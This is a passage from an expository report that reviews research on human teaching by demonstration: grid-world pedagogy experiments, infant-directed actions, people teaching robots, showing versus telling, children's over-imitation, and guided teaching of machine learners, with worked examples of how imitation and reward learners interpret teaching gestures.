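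In the experiment, two of the three goals had a more informative side to enter from. Out of three rounds per goal, the teachers entered from that side 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for the other group. The teachers still took the less informative route about two times in five.

For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but they did differ. Teachers took a swerving path, with more than one change of direction, in 0.83 rounds on average, compared with 0.26 for the other group. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have been trying to signal a direct line to the goal, since a staircase path is the closest a grid allows to a diagonal. People evidently have some ideas about what is informative that the teaching equation doesn't include.

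### Safe and dangerous tiles

The second experiment also began with 60 people, of whom 58 had complete data. This time the grid had white tiles, which were always safe, and a yellow tile that gave points and ended the round. It also had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of these colours was either safe or took away two points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions.

Everyone practised on all eight. They learned which colours were safe by stepping on them and watching the score, then used what they had learned on a new grid that showed no score. In the main part, everyone read which colours were safe. One group played only for points, worth two cents each. The teachers played for the same points, but they also read that another person would watch their moves and apply the lesson to a different grid. The teachers would receive that person's points as well as their own.

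The design depends on the partner facing a different grid. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Communication in Action* that if the grid had been the same, the best lesson would have been to do the task efficiently and let the partner copy each step. Showing differs from doing only when the learner needs something that carries over to a new situation.

People who were just playing took efficient routes and rarely returned to a square they had already visited, averaging 0.10 returns compared with 1.38 for the teachers. The teachers also visited a wider variety of safe colours. Once they had stepped on a coloured tile, they made 87 per cent of their visits to coloured tiles, even when white ones were available, compared with 82 per cent in the other group. The partner learns nothing from a visit to a white tile, because they already know that white is safe.

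The two groups won about the same number of points, which was possible because teachers lost no points for extra steps and could wander over safe tiles, losing only time. Some teachers must have looped far more than others, since the reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 returns, nearly as large as the average.

Extra wandering could also be a sign of carelessness, so Ho and colleagues fitted two models to the paths, one of a person doing the task with some noise and one of a person following the teaching equation. The first model fitted the players better and the second fitted the teachers better, even with the noise in the first set to its best-fitting value.

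### What an ordinary algorithm learned from the paths

Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, an existing algorithm that searches for the tile scores that make the recorded steps most probable. Although this algorithm is a literal learner, it recovered the true scores better from the teachers' paths than from the players'. The same was true when the two models generated the paths.

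Variety explains part of this. Someone who heads straight for the yellow tile may never go near an orange one, so an observer can't tell whether orange tiles are dangerous or just out of the way.

Looping helps for the same reason as crossing the park repeatedly. It brings the person back to the same choice, and each time they make it counts separately. Suppose the marker is next to an orange tile and a white tile that would be equally good steps if orange is safe. Under the softmax rule with a noise of 1, a person steps on orange half the time if it is safe and 12 per cent of the time if it loses them two points. If the learner starts with even odds, one such step raises its belief that orange is safe to 81 per cent. A second raises it to 95 per cent and a third to 99.

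When a teacher loops between orange and white, each step back to white weakens the evidence that orange is safe, because someone avoiding orange would make the same move. The teachers in the experiment instead looped where two safe colours met, so every step was onto a tile that might have been dangerous.

Ho and colleagues helped the algorithm by preventing it from giving any tile except the goal a score above zero. Without that limit, it could have inferred from the loops that the person liked orange tiles, and each return would have supported this inference, just as the second hand-wash in the kitchen supported the washing function. So the experiment shows that uncoached teaching can help a literal learner that already knows the coloured tiles have no positive value. A household robot would seldom know that much about the objects around it.

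### When showing costs something

*Communication in Action* reanalyses the tile data and adds new experiments. Its theory distinguishes instrumental planning, which aims to change the world, from belief-directed planning, which aims to change what an observer believes. A father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes wants both to get the shoes tied and to teach her. In the model, the demonstrator weighs these two aims against each other, so he chooses an informative action only when its effect on the observer's beliefs outweighs any loss to the task.

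To test this, Ho and colleagues designed a grid where teaching could make participants lose points. They lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried the marker over the next tile. The jumpers did this three times in four in rounds where they were strong, and one time in four in rounds where they were weak. Of the 80 participants, 39 just tried to reach the goal. The other 41 also had to convey to a partner whether the jumpers were strong, and they won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

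Jumping towards a red tile loses 2.5 points on average if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak. A person who takes that risk without needing to therefore probably knows that the jumpers are strong. An observer who thinks about why the person jumped can infer this even if the jump fails. If the observer only counted outcomes, a failed jump would instead lower its belief that the jumpers are strong from 50 to 25 per cent.

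The teachers made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the other group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. Ho and colleagues compared two simulated teachers, one that expected an observer who reasons about intentions and one that expected an observer who only counts outcomes. Both made more jumps, but only the first also made riskier ones, and real teachers behaved like the first. They were relying on the observer to infer their intentions, which people can do and many learning programs cannot. A program that only tracked how often jumps succeeded would therefore learn less from such a lesson than the teacher intended, and would sometimes learn the wrong thing.

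New participants then watched recordings of both tasks. With the tiles, seeing a teacher's path instead of a player's raised the odds of judging a colour correctly by a factor of 1.5. Some observers also learned that the demonstrator was trying to communicate, which raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14 but raised their confidence about as much as seeing a teacher's path did. With the jumpers, the teachers' demonstrations more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, and knowing that the demonstrator was trying to communicate made no difference.

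### Exaggeration and pausing

Ho and colleagues describe how a person demonstrating shoe-tying slows down, exaggerates, pauses and repeats the key actions. Their experiments used a marker on a grid, which can't make larger or slower gestures, and measured only where people went and how often they returned. Evidence on slowing down, exaggerating and pausing has to come from studies of people moving real objects.

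Much of the research on how people show a task concerns parents. Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn (2002), in *Evidence for ‘motionese’*, examined how mothers modify their actions for infants. The name is modelled on "motherese", the distinctive way adults speak to babies. According to *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration* (2022), actions for infants differ from actions for adults in the size and speed of the movements, how often they are repeated, how many times the toy changes hands, and how long the parent displays the result. Van Schaik, Meyer and colleagues, in *Motion tracking of parents' infant‐ versus adult‐directed actions*, measured the adjustments precisely with motion tracking and found that some were general and others were specific to the action.

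These changes seem to help infants, but perhaps not for a reason that would apply to a machine. In looking-time studies, babies of 6 to 8 months and of 11 to 13 months preferred to watch the infant-directed version. Holding a baby's attention is useful, but a camera records everything in view regardless. Schreiner (2020), in *Infant-Directed Speech Facilitates Action Learning*, found that mothers' speech predicted how well infants learned an action, over and above the modified movements. The changes may also be a drawback for behaviour cloning, because the parent demonstrates a version of the action that differs from the one the infant should learn.

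Similar changes can appear without any instruction to teach. *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* (2009) reports that long-tailed macaques flossing their teeth with hair paused more often, repeated the action more and kept at it longer in each bout when their infants were nearby. Their total time with the hair was similar either way. It is unclear whether the mothers meant to teach.

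In *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022) had pianists play a piece either for an audience or to teach novices a technique, such as smooth or detached notes (legato and staccato) or loud or soft playing. The pianists' exaggerations were specific to the technique they were teaching. Musical performance is already expressive, so a learner can't assume that every emphasis is part of the lesson.

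### People teaching a robot

In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) asked 59 adults with little or no experience of robots to teach a full-size humanoid robot eight everyday actions, and excluded one who ignored the instructions. The important part was the end position in half of the actions, such as hanging up a phone, and the manner of moving in the others, such as wiping a window with a sponge.

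In their first demonstrations, people took longer over the manner actions (9.8 seconds against 6.6), moved faster, covered a greater range and paused for a smaller share of the time (15 per cent against 18). Vollmer and colleagues interpret these differences as signals of what is relevant, but the differences may come largely from the tasks. Wiping a window takes wider movements than hanging up a phone whoever is watching, and the study had no group that performed the same actions without a learner.

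The robot's behaviour gives better evidence, because the researchers varied it while keeping the tasks the same. After each demonstration, the robot either copied the object's path or moved the object in a straight line to its final position. People gave an average of 1.56 demonstrations when it copied the path and 2.64 when it took the straight line. The average was highest, at 2.99, when the robot took the straight line for an action whose manner mattered, as one would expect if people were correcting a mistake.

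However, people also tended to repeat their demonstrations when only the end position mattered and the robot moved there in a straight line, which the researchers had counted as the right response. The teachers apparently saw an exact copy as more correct whatever the task.

The robot's gaze also affected the demonstrations. When the robot followed the object with its eyes and looked at the person, people moved the object at 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.32 when it stared at a fixed point, and took about two seconds longer. Demonstrations for a robot whose gaze shifted at random did not differ reliably from those for the one that followed the object. Pausing and range of movement did not differ reliably between any of the gaze conditions. None of the robots learned anything, so people were adjusting to a robot that only appeared to be learning.

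The table sorts these findings by the kind of change. A measured change is one that researchers recorded and compared between conditions.

| Change | Measured | Described or not cleanly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: choosing informative routes, objects or risks | Ho and colleagues (routes and tile colours); Ho and colleagues (risky jumps) | |
| Repetition | Ho and colleagues (returns to a square); Vollmer and colleagues (repeats after the robot's attempt); studies of parents and macaques | |
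| Exaggeration: larger, slower or more marked movement | van Schaik and colleagues (parents); Tominaga and colleagues (pianists); Vollmer and colleagues (speed under different gazes) | Range of movement with a robot, where the tasks themselves differed |
| Pausing | The macaque study | The shoe-tying example; pauses with a robot, which did not vary with its gaze |

There is evidence here that deliberate teaching changes what an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm infers, but only for selection and repetition. These are also the two changes that a grid can record.

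### Showing compared with telling

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared teaching by demonstration with teaching by language in a game where a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot character around a screen and collect objects. The objects' values followed an unintuitive rule in which circles were good, squares were bad, and colour determined by how much. The teacher could see the values and, after each of the ten rounds, either sent messages or replayed the level while the learner watched.

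The researchers also varied whether the teacher could see the shapes and colours. Here are the mean final scores for 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone:

| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Playing alone, seeing the values | 168 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees only the values | 105 |
| Messages, teacher sees shapes and colours | 100 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees shapes and colours | 98 |
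| Messages, teacher sees only the values | 59 |
| Playing alone, seeing only shapes and colours | 59 |

Messages worked about as well as demonstrations when the teacher and learner saw the same features, but no better than having no teacher when they saw different ones. Teachers who couldn't see the colours wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which doesn't help on the next level. Demonstrations remained effective because a teacher can collect a valuable object without knowing what it looks like to the learner. People who teach a machine often face the same problem, because they don't know which features of a scene it uses.

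In *Show or tell?*, a follow-up with a similar game, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied the complexity of the rule being taught. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as all blue objects being good, while the hardest combined colour, shape and fill. After ten rounds, learners judged all eight kinds of object. Among the 208 pairs who finished, language conveyed the rule better overall, and its advantage grew with the rule's complexity. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a rule simpler than the true one. For example, someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that triangles are good and miss the exceptions.

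A second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the features from some of the teachers. Again, this made teaching through language much less effective and barely changed teaching by demonstration. With the moderately complicated rules, teachers who gave demonstrations found the game easy, while their learners, who were left with most of the work, found it hard.

These teachers' demonstrations are harder to reconcile with the tile experiment. In the 2020 game, most teachers just played for the highest score, and their totals did not differ reliably from those of people playing alone. In the second 2023 experiment, 75 per cent of the demonstrations earned the maximum score. Most of these people behaved like literal teachers, even though they knew they were teaching.

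Lost points can't explain this in the 2020 game, because the points from a demonstration didn't count. The learner could see the teacher's score, so a teacher could have shown exactly what a pink circle was worth by collecting one and stopping. Sumers and colleagues looked for strategies like this among the demonstrations that fell short of the best score and found no clear ones.

A better explanation may be that playing well was already a fairly good way to teach. Collecting the good objects and leaving the bad ones reveals something about both. The eight-second limit also left no room for loops. On the coloured tiles, the efficient path could miss the informative squares altogether, so teachers had an obvious reason to depart from it. Both results would then be consistent with people improving on a demonstration that is plainly uninformative, but not searching for the best one when an ordinary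 performance seems adequate.

### Limits of the evidence

The grid experiments compared players who had no audience with teachers who had an audience, a request to teach and a bonus that depended on the partner, so they can't separate the effects of these differences. In this report's terms, the players were in the position of unaware demonstrators, the teachers were uncoached, and no group matched the aware demonstrator in between. Some of the looping might have appeared if people had only known that someone was watching, since such knowledge alone changed how people played the bargaining game studied by Treiman and colleagues.

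Before teaching, each teacher had also spent eight rounds working out the safe colours for themselves, so they knew from experience what a newcomer would be unsure about. Few people who demonstrate a task to a robot have had to learn it from the robot's position. The teachers were also given an exact statement of the reward function, which was one of only eight, while someone teaching a robot to tidy a kitchen may not have worked out their own preferences so clearly.

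In the tile experiment, the researchers paid each teacher a small amount, calculated as if the partner had done as well as possible. The teachers received no feedback on whether their lessons worked and couldn't adjust them, so the results describe first attempts. Practice might have improved their teaching, or it might have led them to drop the loops once they saw that a plain path was enough.

The largest remaining gap is that none of these experiments establishes whether people would choose the same loops, detours and risks for a machine they knew was learning from them. Teachers who took risky jumps were counting on a human partner to work out why, and the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm received their tile paths only afterwards. Vollmer and colleagues did have people demonstrate actions to a machine, but it learned nothing, and nobody taught the same actions to a human for comparison.

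## Experiments on learners who copy too much

A learner can misunderstand a demonstration by treating everything the teacher does as part of the task, and so copy actions that do nothing to achieve its goal. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Most of the evidence comes from young children, and some experiments directly test whether learners copy more when they think someone is teaching them.

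### The puzzle boxes

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 three- and four-year-olds at Scottish nurseries. A human demonstrator showed each learner how to get a reward out of a box with a metal tool. The demonstrator first removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed the tool into the hole beneath, where it only hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front, pushed the tool in and pulled out the reward. One box was opaque. The other was clear, so the learners could see the tool stop at the barrier.

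Each learner saw three demonstrations before their first attempt and another before each of the next two, then did the same with the other box. Horner and Whiten measured copying by the share of tool insertions that went into the useless top hole. These are the medians:

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
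| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees dropped the useless step once they could see that it was useless, and those who started with the clear box mostly left it out with the opaque box too. The children kept copying it even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward and had left the room. But children in a pilot study had said they thought the game was about copying, and the experimenter's absence may not have changed that impression.

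Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the phenomenon and tried hard to prevent it. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot unnecessary actions. For instance, the experimenter tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children who said the feather wasn't needed. The experimenter then used both necessary and unnecessary steps to get a toy turtle out of a new, mostly transparent object, and left the child alone to get it out "however you want".

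Children who had watched an adult open an object were more likely to use its irrelevant mechanism than children who had received the same training but had not watched anyone open it. The odds were 147 times as high for one object, and 22 and 5 times as high for the other two. The first figure is so large partly because few children touched that mechanism without having seen an adult use it. Children who had done best in training copied as much as the rest.

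The children didn't copy every detail, though. One useless step was turning a wire basket, and the experimenter sometimes used an awkward handle to do it. Of the children who saw this and copied the turn, 78 per cent found an easier way to do it.

The researchers then told the children that the study was over. The experimenter pretended to be in a hurry and asked each child to check whether the turtles were back in the objects. Copying fell reliably for only one of the three objects, and even there it remained well above the level of children who had seen no demonstration. Another 29 children heard an explicit warning that the experimenter might do something silly and that they should do only what they had to. They copied about as much as children who got no warning, although with so few children the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

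### What a teacher puts in

In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) varied what the demonstrator seemed to know. Preschool children watched an experimenter try five sequences of three actions on a toy, such as squishing it, pulling it and shaking it. The toy played music whenever the last two actions were a certain pair, and stayed silent otherwise. The first action varied, so the last two might be enough, or the toy might need three actions but more than one first action would work.

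For 27 children, the experimenter claimed not to know how the toy worked and acted surprised when it played. Ten of these children copied a full sequence that had worked, seven performed only the last two actions, and ten did something else. The seven had never seen the two actions performed alone, so they apparently worked out the shorter method from the pattern of successes and failures. Another 27 children saw the same sequences from an experimenter who offered to show them how the toy worked. Fourteen copied a full sequence, none used the short one, and 13 did something else. Buchsbaum and colleagues ran these as separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the drop from seven children using the short method to none is striking.

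It makes sense for a learner to copy more from a teacher than from an experimenter who doesn't know how the toy works. Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the toy needs all three actions and that the last two are enough. An experimenter who always tries three actions would do the same in either case, so seeing the sequence work leaves the learner's belief at 1/2. A teacher who shows only sequences that work has to show three actions if all three are necessary, but can show either the long or the short sequence if two are enough. The short sequence would make the learner certain that two are enough, while the long one would leave the belief at 1/2, so under the teaching equation with a power of 1, the teacher shows the long one only a third of the time. A learner who sees the long sequence from a teacher should therefore raise the belief that all three actions are necessary from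 1/2 to 3/4.

Buchsbaum and colleagues used a larger version of this model, in which more than one sequence can work. They fit its two parameters to data from the children who had watched the ignorant experimenter, and the model then predicted the taught children's choices with a correlation of 0.99. That high a correlation is less impressive given that the model only had to match the frequencies of a few kinds of response.

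### What a teacher leaves out

The same reasoning applies to what a teacher leaves out. For *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues built a toy out of plastic pipes with four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a musical pad and a mirror. Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to only squeak or to both squeak and light up. An adult who finds the squeaker by accident gives the child no information about the light. A teacher who knew about the light would probably have shown it. If the teacher demonstrates only the squeaker, the child's belief that there is no light should therefore rise from 1/2 to 3/4, by the same arithmetic as before.

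Eighty-five children aged four to six then played with the toy for as long as they liked:

| What the child saw first | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| An adult taught the squeaker | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| An adult taught the squeaker, then had to leave suddenly | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| An adult found the squeaker by accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 |

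The adult who left suddenly had given the same lesson as the first, with the same words and gestures, so the two groups should have been equally interested in the squeaker. But an adult who breaks off a lesson may have had more to show, so the omission is weaker evidence that there was nothing else to show. However, the main statistical test compared the first group with the other three combined, so it doesn't on its own establish a difference between these two groups.

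In a second experiment, 64 children watched an adult use the squeaker in different situations. Those taught directly found 0.50 other functions on average, and those who overheard the adult teaching another child found 0.75. Children found more when they had overheard the adult teaching a parent (1.31) or had watched the adult use the squeaker for fun (1.00). Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children assume other children know roughly what they know, so a lesson meant for another child applies to them too. A lesson for an adult might leave out things the adult already knows. The children learned to use the squeaker equally well in both cases, though they may have paid less attention to a lesson for their parent.

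Teaching therefore had a drawback. The taught children's inference would have been correct if the teacher had shown everything the toy could do, but the experimenter had hidden three functions. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting learners explore before teaching them, especially when the teacher doesn't know everything about the subject. Ouyang and Frank conjecture that wrong examples also do particular damage when the learner expects a helpful teacher. In their study, people teaching text patterns mislabelled 6.6 per cent of the examples.

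### Why children copy steps they can see are useless

*'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reserves the term for copying actions that the learner can see are irrelevant. By that definition, the children with the musical toy were not over-imitating. They couldn't see how the toy worked, so copying the teacher's whole sequence was a sensible guess. It is harder to explain why children copy the useless step when the box is transparent.

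Lyons and colleagues think children make a mistake about cause and effect, automatically treating any deliberate action on an unfamiliar object as part of how the object works. This would explain why training and warnings made so little difference. Their best evidence comes from an object with two halves. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half and then took the turtle out of the other. The odds of children copying the useless action were about five times as high when a connector joined the halves as when there was a gap between them. With the gap, children copied the action no more than would be expected if they had never seen it. Children who simply enjoyed copying would have done so either way. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* provides some further support, citing an experiment in which children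 copied a useless action less when the adult performed it with a different tool from the one used for the useful action.

But a mistaken belief can't explain all the copying. Hoehl and colleagues describe experiments in which children copied useless steps that came after the goal had been achieved, or kept using useless steps after watching someone succeed without them. In another experiment, children who copied a useless action were more likely than those who didn't to call it silly afterwards.

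Children who copy a useless step may see the demonstration as a social norm that shows how the task is supposed to be done. There is good evidence for this explanation. When a puppet leaves out the useless step, children often object and say that it did the task wrong. They also copy more when an adult presents the action as a convention than as a way to get a result. They copy the step less if it would make the experimenter lose something valuable, as one would expect if a norm against harming people outweighs the norm about the task.

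A third group of researchers emphasises affiliation, the wish to be like someone or get along with them. In an experiment that Hoehl and colleagues review, children watched one adult use unnecessary steps and another skip them. One adult then left, and the other gave them the box. Children tended to use the method of the adult who had stayed. However, a wish to please that adult wouldn't explain why children correct a puppet. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* also reports that children copied kind and unkind adults equally at first, and preferred the kind one's method only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task.

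Adults over-imitate too, even when nobody is teaching them. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a real visitor approached, an accomplice posing as a visitor opened the box, adding some useless steps. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied every useless step, although nobody had asked them to and they didn't know they were in an experiment. Practice reduces over-imitation only a little. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information*, adults and children copied 46 per cent of the unnecessary actions on their first attempt and 38 per cent on their third.

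Hoehl and colleagues conclude that the causes of over-imitation vary with the situation, which fits the evidence better than any single explanation does. For example, children usually leave out actions that don't touch the box when they are alone, but often copy them when the experimenter stays in the room. Children evidently don't need to think they are being taught to over-imitate. In one series of experiments, five-year-olds copied useless steps about as often from a stranger who ignored them as from an adult who addressed them directly.

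The adult's manner mattered more in correcting the mistake. Children who had learned the long method from a friendly, communicative adult kept using it after a silent stranger showed them the short one, but they switched if the second adult spoke to them and made eye contact.

### A machine that watches someone circle

Suppose a person on the grid of coloured tiles wants to show a robot that orange tiles are safe. On the way to the goal, they reach a block of four orange tiles, circle it twice and move on. Real teachers looped over safe tiles in much the same way.

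A behaviour cloner learns to circle. The person stood on the entry tile three times, circling after the first two and leaving after the third. A cloner whose actions depend only on its current tile therefore learns to circle from there with probability 2/3. It will circle twice on average, but a third of the time it won't circle at all, and occasionally it will circle many times. If it always takes the most common action, it will never leave. A cloner that remembers its previous steps could reproduce the two circles exactly. Even then, it would not have learned that orange tiles are safe, and might not take a short cut across them elsewhere.

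A reward learner asks which reward function would make someone circle. Suppose it considers three, all equally likely at first, and uses the softmax rule with a noise of 1:

- If orange is dangerous and each tile loses two points, one circle loses eight, and hardly anyone would do it.
- If orange is safe and extra steps are free, going round is as good as leaving. Each choice has a probability of 1/2, so circling twice and then leaving has a probability of 1/8, or 0.125.
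- If circling is valuable, so that going round again is always worth one point more than leaving, the person circles 73 per cent of the time. Circling twice and then leaving has a probability of 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.144.

The learner can practically rule out danger, as the teacher wanted, but it assigns the correct explanation a probability of only 47 per cent, against 53 per cent for the idea that circling is valuable. A third circle for emphasis would change these figures to 37 and 63 per cent. Teaching also becomes more misleading if it takes effort. If each circle loses the person one point in time when orange is merely safe, the probability of the correct explanation after two circles is 27 per cent. A robot that acted on the wrong explanation would keep circling for as long as it could, even though the person stopped after two rounds.

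The designer can reduce this risk by making the wrong explanation unlikely from the start. If the learner starts with a 5 per cent probability that circling is valuable and divides the rest equally among the other explanations, two free circles raise the probability of the correct explanation to 89 per cent. Ho and colleagues went further by ruling out positive scores for every tile except the goal.

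A pedagogic learner can explain the circles differently, because it expects someone who is teaching that orange is safe to make them. When the children with the musical toy decided which actions were necessary, they assumed that a teacher includes what matters, and this led them to copy more. A robot that did the same would copy the circles. To infer that orange is safe, it must also consider that the teacher may have included an action to inform it rather than to accomplish the task.

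Programs that teach other programs can avoid the problem by never making such gestures. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze et al., 2021) proposes a rule for choosing demonstrations that works for both behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. The teacher chooses demonstrations that are likely under the target behaviour but unlikely under the learner's current behaviour. All the demonstrations come from the target behaviour, so if that behaviour is to go straight to the goal, the rule will never select circling. The method sped up learning in a driving simulator, but it doesn't help when the teachers are people, who add gestures on their own.

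This research includes no direct tests of over-imitation in machines. The puzzle-box learners were people and other primates, and the simulated learners of Yengera and colleagues never encountered a useless action. These experiments don't show whether the robot policies and language models of 2025 and 2026 copy steps that they have enough information to recognise as useless. Researchers could test this by adapting the clear and opaque boxes. They would train a model on demonstrations with a useless step, vary whether its inputs reveal that the step is useless, and compare it with a model trained on demonstrations without that step.

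## Trials of telling people how to teach a machine

The teachers in the grid experiments had to work out for themselves which moves would be informative. Cakmak and Thomaz ran four online experiments to test whether people teach better when told how. Each participant taught a simulated robot to sort things into two categories by showing it labelled examples. The participants who got no guidance still had a reason to be efficient. In the first experiment, for instance, whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples would win a bonus. If the guided group did better, it is therefore unlikely to be because they tried harder.

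### Teaching a robot what an angry face is

The first experiment used cartoon faces with up to 16 features, each of which had two possible forms. A face counted as angry if the outer ends of its eyebrows were raised and its mouth turned down, whatever the rest of it looked like. The guided participants followed these steps:

1. Put together one angry face and show it to the robot as an example.
2. Leave the eyebrows and mouth alone, switch every other feature to its opposite form, and show the result as a second angry face.
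3. Starting from that second face, switch only the eyebrows, and show the result as a face that isn't angry.
4. Put the eyebrows back, switch only the mouth, and show that as another face that isn't angry.

This works for the same reason as the lesson about grass that is open on dry, light days. With 16 features, the first face leaves 65,536 possible rules, and the second leaves four: eyebrows, mouth, both or neither. Each of the last two faces halves that number, leaving the robot with one rule after four examples.

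Many unguided teachers changed the features one at a time, which would make sense for a human pupil who can't follow many changes at once. This is slow for the robot, because ruling out the irrelevant features this way would take 14 separate faces, for a total of 17 examples.

Cakmak and Thomaz recruited 160 people to teach a robot one of four concepts and gave half of them guidance. They compared the groups after the number of examples a perfect teacher would have needed, which ranged from four for the angry face to ten for the longest concept. By then, the robot's average accuracy was 0.82 with guided teachers and 0.39 with unguided ones. The robot was never wrong, because it gave an answer only when all the remaining rules agreed. Otherwise it replied that it was not sure, which lowered its accuracy. By the end of the lesson, 41 of the 80 guided teachers had narrowed the robot down to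 the right rule, compared with 17 of the 80 unguided ones. Guided lessons also took less time.

Only 17 of the guided teachers followed the procedure perfectly, although 57 said they had had no problems with it. So at least 40 people must have departed from it without noticing or without thinking it worth mentioning. Everyone who reported difficulty following it named the steps with faces that weren't angry. They had trouble remembering what the original face looked like and which features they had already switched. These steps matter because a robot that has seen only the two angry faces can classify with certainty only a quarter of all possible faces, those with the right eyebrows and mouth. The third example raises this to three quarters and the fourth to all of them.

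Cakmak and Thomaz propose two remedies. The interface could store earlier faces so that the teacher can start from one of them. Or the teacher could show the two angry faces and leave the tedious part to the robot, which would switch one feature at a time and ask whether the face was still angry. The number of examples would be the same, but the teacher would do only the steps that people find easy.

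Some unguided teachers partly understood what makes a good example. When asked about their strategy, 18 of the 80 described at least two steps of the procedure. Two described all of it, and one of those two also carried it out perfectly. *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), an earlier study by the same researchers, Cakmak and Thomaz, found similarly mixed results. Of 24 people who taught a physical robot to recognise a "house" made of two paper shapes, 22 sensibly began with a house. But only two ever changed all the irrelevant features at once, and only about a third of the non-house examples were as informative as possible. In a follow-up with a simulated robot, people who were given the procedure could use it to teach much faster, though they again found some parts easier than others.

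### Rules of thumb

A step-by-step procedure exists only for some kinds of concept. For the rest, Cakmak and Thomaz tried the rule of thumb that teachers should choose borderline examples. They first tested it on the faces, where they could compare it with the procedure. Forty new participants read instructions to make their angry faces as different from each other as possible and their other faces almost angry. These instructions describe the four examples above reasonably well, but omit their number and order.

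The rule of thumb worked better than no guidance but less well than the procedure. People who used it complained that they didn't know how many faces to show or when to stop. With the longest concept, they took slightly more time than unguided teachers and asked the robot more questions. The comparison is a little weaker than the first because these participants took part in a separate experiment, so chance differences between the groups may have contributed to the results.

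Guidance can also fail when the teacher and the machine rely on different features. In the third experiment, 40 people taught a program to tell polar bears from other animals by choosing examples from 50 photographs. The program compared only the colours in different parts of the picture, and the instructions explained this. Guided teachers were told to pick pictures that were easy to confuse. Many chose other animals in snow, or seals against blue water, which were borderline cases for the program. But they also favoured a picture of a panda, which resembles a polar bear to a person who knows what a bear is but was not a borderline case in terms of colour. The guided group was more accurate after five examples, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Both groups finished close to perfect, as one might expect with so few pictures.

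In the fourth experiment, people created the examples themselves by drawing the Greek letter alpha with a mouse and then drawing things that weren't alphas. Those told to draw near-misses trained more accurate programs and took less time on average. Cakmak and Thomaz tested the programs on letters that 20 other people had drawn in the ordinary way, so the near-misses helped with normal handwriting as well as odd cases.

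All four experiments concern categories, such as angry faces, and recognising a category doesn't require inferring what someone wants. Cakmak and Thomaz report that, in separate work, a rule of thumb had similar effects when people taught an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. That task is closer to inferring goals, though the teachers still knew the goal in advance.

### Information about the learner without advice

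Cakmak and Thomaz doubted that people would work out a good teaching strategy just from seeing how the learner works, since even a theorist would have trouble deriving the best examples from a description of the algorithm. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that they were right.

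The researchers recruited 791 people to train cartoon dogs by giving numerical rewards between −1 and 1. Each dog lived on a row of four tiles, with its home just beyond the right-hand end, and had to learn to walk home from every tile. It always started on the tile next to home. If the teacher rewarded it for going home from there, it would never visit the other tiles or learn what to do on them. The best strategy was to drive the dog to the far end first, by rewarding steps in the wrong direction or punishing steps in the right one, and then teach it the right direction tile by tile. A perfect teacher would need 11 steps on average.

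All participants could see the dog's current preferences on a display. For half of them, the display also changed as they moved the reward slider, so they could preview the effect of each reward before giving it. The preview did not raise the success rate (p = 0.42). It made successful lessons a little shorter, but they still took about 21 steps or more.

The type of dog made much more difference. Participants succeeded with about half of the dogs that gave weight only to the immediate reward and adjusted quickly to it, but with less than a quarter of those that gave heavy weight to later rewards. In theory, a perfect teacher can train both kinds equally fast. The gap supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion that giving people a simpler robot to teach may help. The preview showed people what a given reward would do next, but they still had to discover a plan that started by teaching the dog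 the wrong thing. Nobody received that plan as an instruction, so the experiment can't show how much explicit guidance would have helped.

### Manuals, tutorials and videos for robots

Demonstrating something to a physical robot requires skills besides choosing good examples. In *Teaching People How to Teach Robots* (2014), Cakmak and Takayama left 30 people aged 19 to 70 alone with a two-armed robot and asked them to program four skills, such as moving a pill bottle and folding a towel. People moved the robot's arms by hand and used spoken commands to save each pose. Everyone had a one-page manual. Ten also had a written tutorial, and ten had a video, less than four minutes long, of somebody carrying out the tutorial.

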